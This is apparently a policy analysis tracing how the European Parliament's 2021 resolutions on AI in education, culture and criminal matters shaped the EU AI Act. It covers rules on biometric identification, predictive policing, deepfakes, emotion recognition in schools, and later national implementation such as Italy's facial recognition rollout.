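Paragraph 61 of Verheyen's report calls for clearer conditions on using protected images, music and films as input for training AI, but doesn't specify whether developers should need permission or have to pay. Parliament went further on 10 March 2026, when it adopted a resolution on the subject by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, members called current law insufficient and recommended an additional legal framework for licensing.

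Verheyen and two other EPP members, Axel Voss and Daniel Buda, co-signed amendments to the 2026 text (European Parliament, 2026). One amendment only added a reference to a study on generative AI and copyright by Parliament's policy department, so it is weak evidence of her views. By September 2026, Sousa Silva, a Portuguese member of her group, was drafting a new own-initiative report on the cultural and creative sectors in the age of AI. European Visual Artists' *EVA Statement* (2026) commented on that report.

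Deepfakes are realistic synthetic images or videos, often of real people. In paragraph 91, members asked for legal rules against malicious deepfakes. In paragraph 92, they asked for a "strict limitation" on using deepfakes in elections and for a notice on "all" deepfakes stating that the material is not original. They made no exception to the notice requirement for satire or for a film that makes an actor look younger, although Verheyen had listed both among the harmless or creative uses. The report is also inconsistent about how easy deepfakes are to detect. According to recital AN, "most deepfake material is easy to spot", while Verheyen wrote in her explanatory statement that humans cannot tell deepfakes from authentic content.

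### Why so few members objected

CULT adopted the report on 16 March 2021 by 25 votes to 0, with 4 abstentions. The committee's minutes list the adoption under 15 March, when members voted on the amendments. Members had tabled 403 amendments and adopted 151. All four abstentions came from the two groups to the right of the EPP, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Identity and Democracy (ID), though one member of each group voted in favour. The plenary adopted the report on 19 May by 623 votes to 12, according to Parltrack.

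The text itself explains much of this. CULT took passages from all four of the other committees, whose rapporteurs came from four different political groups, and often kept their competing demands. Members who wanted all of education to count as high-risk could cite paragraph 12, and those with doubts could cite paragraph 42. On the hardest copyright questions, members asked for studies. The report also offered something to almost everyone, including money for schools, teacher training and support for film subtitles.

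The report directly threatened few interests other than those of the large platforms. The EU treaties leave the content of teaching and the organisation of school systems to the member states, so many of the report's requests only encouraged governments to act. It is also hard to argue publicly that a machine should decide a child's final mark without supervision. Vitanov's report, by contrast, would have taken away tools that many EPP members thought the police needed.

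The EPP's votes on biometrics suggest that the wording of a ban mattered to its members as well as the subject. When LIBE voted on its opinion for CULT, which included a ban on biometric identification in schools, 17 EPP members voted in favour and one, Javier Zarzalejos, voted against. The opinion covered many other matters, so the vote was not on biometrics alone. But unlike the ban on mass surveillance in Vitanov's report, the schools ban had an exception for uses "allowed by law".

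## How far the demands reached the AI Act

The table tracks eight subjects through the 2021 resolutions, the Commission's April 2021 proposal, Parliament's June 2023 position and the final Act. The last column shows who proposed each rule and what happened to it in negotiation.

| Subject | 2021 resolutions | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
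| Live biometric identification in public places | Ban where it leads to mass surveillance; police moratorium on facial identification | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Commission's rule, tightened by Parliament, mostly restored in negotiation |
| Biometric identification on recordings | Police moratorium on facial identification, except of victims | High-risk | Ban, except for serious crimes and with a judge's approval | High-risk; some searches need authorisation | Parliament's ban weakened |
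| Predicting who will offend | Opposed | High-risk | Ban | Ban if based solely on profiling or personality | Parliament's ban weakened |
| Face databases built by scraping | Ban on police use of private databases | No specific rule | Ban on building them | Ban on building them | Added by Parliament, kept |
| Social scoring | Ban | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone | Commission's rule, widened |
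| Emotion recognition in schools | No demand | Duty to inform people | Ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons | Added by Parliament, slightly weakened |
| Education as high-risk | All of it, or only after a study | Admission and assessment | Also choice of level and exam monitoring | The same four uses | Commission's list, extended by Parliament |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Before any police or court use | None | Almost all users of high-risk systems | Public bodies and some private users | Parliament's duty weakened |

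### Proposal, amendments and deal

Many of the demands for a future AI law in Verheyen's resolution were already in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). Its list of high-risk systems, Annex III, included software that decides who gets into a school or university and software for assessing students. The proposal also required a notice on deepfakes. The education entries were much narrower than paragraph 12 of the resolution, which covered education as a whole. They were closer to the "certain" applications that the internal market committee had wanted.

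The proposal also required human oversight, though in a weaker form than Verheyen's "full human supervision". Under the final Act, the maker must design a high-risk system so that a person can understand and override it, and the school must assign someone competent to oversee it. The Act does not forbid software from setting a final mark. It also did not adopt the resolution's ban on biometric identification in schools. Article 5 bans live recognition only for law enforcement, so it does not cover a school that wants face recognition at its gate, but the school must still comply with data protection law.

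Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its amendments to the Commission's proposal deleted all three exceptions to the ban on live recognition. They also deleted the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", so the ban would have applied to shops and stadiums as well. In one respect this went further than Vitanov's 2021 resolution, which had exempted the identification of crime victims from its moratorium. The 2023 text would have forbidden police to use live face recognition even to look for a missing child.

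Some of the new bans had no basis in either resolution, including those on emotion recognition in schools and on systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or political orientation. *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) listed the second of these among Parliament's additions.

The negotiators then restored the exceptions for live recognition, but in a narrower form than the Commission had proposed. Police may look for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and search for suspects in serious crimes. The Commission would have allowed searches for suspects in 32 types of offence that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final Act limits them to 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Parliament's total ban did not make it into the Act, but it may have helped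 to win these limits.

Two of Vitanov's demands are almost entirely absent from the Act. It has no moratorium on facial recognition, and the closest provision requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year. Members had also wanted to ban AI that proposes judicial decisions, but the Act classifies software that helps a judge apply the law to the facts as high-risk, as the Commission had proposed.

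A ban on scraping reached the AI Act, but it differs from what members requested in 2021. They wanted to stop police from using private databases such as Clearview's. Article 5 instead forbids anyone to create or expand a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or camera footage. This directly affects Clearview's business model, but it does not in itself forbid police from searching a private database built by other means.

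### Four cases

Suppose police searching for a bombing suspect want a station's cameras to compare every passer-by with his photo. Vitanov's moratorium would have prevented this, and the ban on mass surveillance might have prevented it even after the moratorium ended.

Under the final Act the search can be legal, but only if the country has passed a law that allows it. Terrorism is among the 16 types of offence. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. The search must be limited in time, place and person. In an emergency the police can start at once and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

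Suppose a shop's camera films a robber and police want to compare a still with their database of photos. The moratorium would also have suspended this search. Parliament's 2023 text would have allowed such searches only with a judge's prior approval and for crimes on a short list in the EU treaties. That list includes terrorism and drug trafficking but not ordinary robbery, so the police could not have made the search.

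The final Act lets police make a first identification of a potential suspect without authorisation if it is based on facts directly linked to the crime. If they then want to trace the suspect through a month of recordings from the city's cameras, they need approval from a judicial or administrative authority no later than 48 hours after they start. The Act also forbids police to search recordings indiscriminately, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Of the four cases, this is probably the one where the final rules are furthest from Parliament's position.

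In 2021 MEPs opposed all use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The final Act bans such predictions only if they are based "solely" on profiling or on an assessment of the person's personality and characteristics. For example, it is illegal to use a program to score a man's risk of committing a burglary from only his nationality, address and number of children. But if police already have objective facts that link him to a burglary, they may use software to support their own assessment of his involvement.

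Some cases fall between these and are harder to classify. Annex III lists some systems that assess past criminal behaviour as high-risk, which implies that they can be legal. A vendor might therefore add criminal records to a profile and argue that the score is no longer based solely on profiling. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which do not bind the courts, also treat forecasts about places as generally outside the ban, so a map of streets at risk of burglary remains legal.

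The AI Act prohibits schools from using cameras to infer from pupils' faces whether they are bored, unless the system serves a medical or safety purpose. Verheyen's resolution did not address this use. Its paragraph on biometrics concerned identification, and inferring emotions does not require identifying anyone. In Vitanov's resolution, members only noted that the science was contested. The Commission's guidelines count attention and interest as emotions, so a school could not avoid the ban by calling the software an attention monitor. Software that tracks pupils' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, without inferring emotions, is not prohibited but is classified as high-risk.

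### Did the resolutions influence the Act?

The wording on crime prediction is the best evidence that the demands influenced the AI Act. In April 2021 the Commission classed crime prediction systems as high-risk. Six months later MEPs opposed predictions about "individuals or groups" based on past behaviour, group membership or location. The ban Parliament proposed in 2023 also covered persons "or groups thereof" and mentioned location and past criminal behaviour. Negotiators then removed most of the resemblance by deleting the references to groups and location and narrowing the ban with the word "solely".

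A legal commentary from the University of Luxembourg found that the Act also echoes Vitanov's resolution in its rules on technical documentation, record-keeping, human intervention and fundamental rights impact assessments. But the Commission had proposed documentation, traceability and human oversight before Parliament adopted the resolution. Only the impact assessment was missing from its proposal, and the Commission's expert group on AI had recommended such assessments in 2019. The Act requires the assessment for most high-risk systems that public bodies use, which covers far more than the police and courts that members had in mind, but it does not require these bodies to publish the full assessment.

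Some evidence also suggests that the Commission knew of the two reports when it wrote its proposal. Its explanatory memorandum listed 2021 "resolutions" on AI in criminal matters and in education, culture and the audiovisual sector, although Parliament had not yet adopted either. The Commission mentioned these only as background, but said it had taken into account Parliament's October 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI, for which Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, was rapporteur.

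Several of the people who later negotiated the Act spoke in the debate on Vitanov's report. Benifei, who became one of the Act's two rapporteurs, spoke for the Socialists. Commissioner Johansson had just defended the exceptions in Article 5 of the draft Act as "very well-defined". According to Parliament's record, Benifei argued that the risk of abuse was too great and that Parliament should remove them. Parliament did so twenty months later. Benifei also objected to letting companies assess their own police software before selling it, but the final Act still allows this for most such systems.

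Tudorache, the other rapporteur, was more cautious. He opposed mass surveillance and mass social scoring, but he wanted to invest in the technology "until it is good enough to serve our values" and did not ask for the exceptions to be removed. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an early summary of the procedure, lists Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, and Kim van Sparrentak among the shadow rapporteurs. During the debate, both had called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, and Hahn described the vote on Vitanov's report as a signal for the coming law. Computer Weekly reported that European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, also thought the report could influence later debates on the Act.

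Marcel Kolaja wrote the internal market committee's opinion on Vitanov's report and then CULT's opinion on the Act, while Verheyen chaired CULT. In his draft, published by the European Parliament (2022), he welcomed the Commission's proposal but wanted to classify more uses in education, media and culture as high-risk and to amend Article 5. CULT adopted the opinion by 24 votes to 0 in June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence adopted* (2022). The committee asked for software that detects cheating in tests to count as high-risk because, as Kolaja put it, passing an exam makes "a huge difference".

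Annex III of the AI Act now covers exam monitoring, as the 2022 opinion from Verheyen's committee requested. This is the clearest link between the committee and the Act, but it does not go back to Verheyen's 2021 resolution, which did not mention it.

These members might have wanted the same things without the resolutions. Others were making similar demands at the time. In January 2021 Parliament had already adopted a resolution by Gilles Lebreton, a French member of Identity and Democracy, by 364 votes to 274. According to Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*, the resolution invited the Commission to consider a moratorium on facial recognition by public authorities in public spaces and on premises used for education.

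The EU's data protection authorities went further in their joint opinion of June 2021. They called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and similar features in publicly accessible spaces. Paragraph 26 of Vitanov's resolution has nearly the same list but omits faces. The authorities also wanted to ban most emotion recognition. Neither of the 2021 resolutions did, so the joint opinion better explains the 2023 position on that point. Benifei cited the European Data Protection Supervisor in the debate. In November 2021 Fair Trials and 114 other organisations published a joint call for an Act that put fundamental rights first.

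The wider ban on social scoring may have come from the Council of the EU rather than Parliament. A Council draft of 2021 extended the ban to private companies some eighteen months before Parliament voted to do the same.

Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows 153 of the 158 voting EPP members in favour, although the group had opposed Vitanov's report. Of the 29 voting members of the Left, who had wanted a ban on facial recognition in public, 21 voted against. A vote on a whole law is weak evidence of views on any one article, but the reversal makes sense on live recognition, the most disputed question. There, the side that lost the vote in 2021 got more of what it wanted, since the final rules contain the kind of limits that Tom Vandenkendelaere had proposed for the EPP in that year's debate.

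### Italy and the delayed duties

Whether Article 5 limits live recognition in practice depends partly on national governments. According to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions, a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Fines that large should deter a software company, but each member state decides how far public bodies such as the police can be fined.

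Italy is an early test of the Act. On 30 July 2026 its Chamber of Deputies halted a vote on a new law on facial recognition and video surveillance after opposition criticism, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). The next day, *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) reported an EU warning that using AI to monitor citizens would break the Act. On 1 October, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the country had begun using the technology, while the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

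Switching on such a system is legal under the Act only if Italian law and each search stay within the three exceptions. Parliament's 2023 text would have made every use in a public place illegal.

The amendment to the Act that Parliament approved in June 2026 postpones some of the high-risk duties. It passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, the European Parliament announced. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

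Because of the delay, police do not yet need the Act's authorisation to trace a suspect through recordings, although data protection law and national rules still apply. Until the end of 2027, schools and universities also need not follow the Act's rules on documentation and human oversight when they use software to mark exams or rank applicants. The Act's ban on using AI to infer pupils' emotions already applies.
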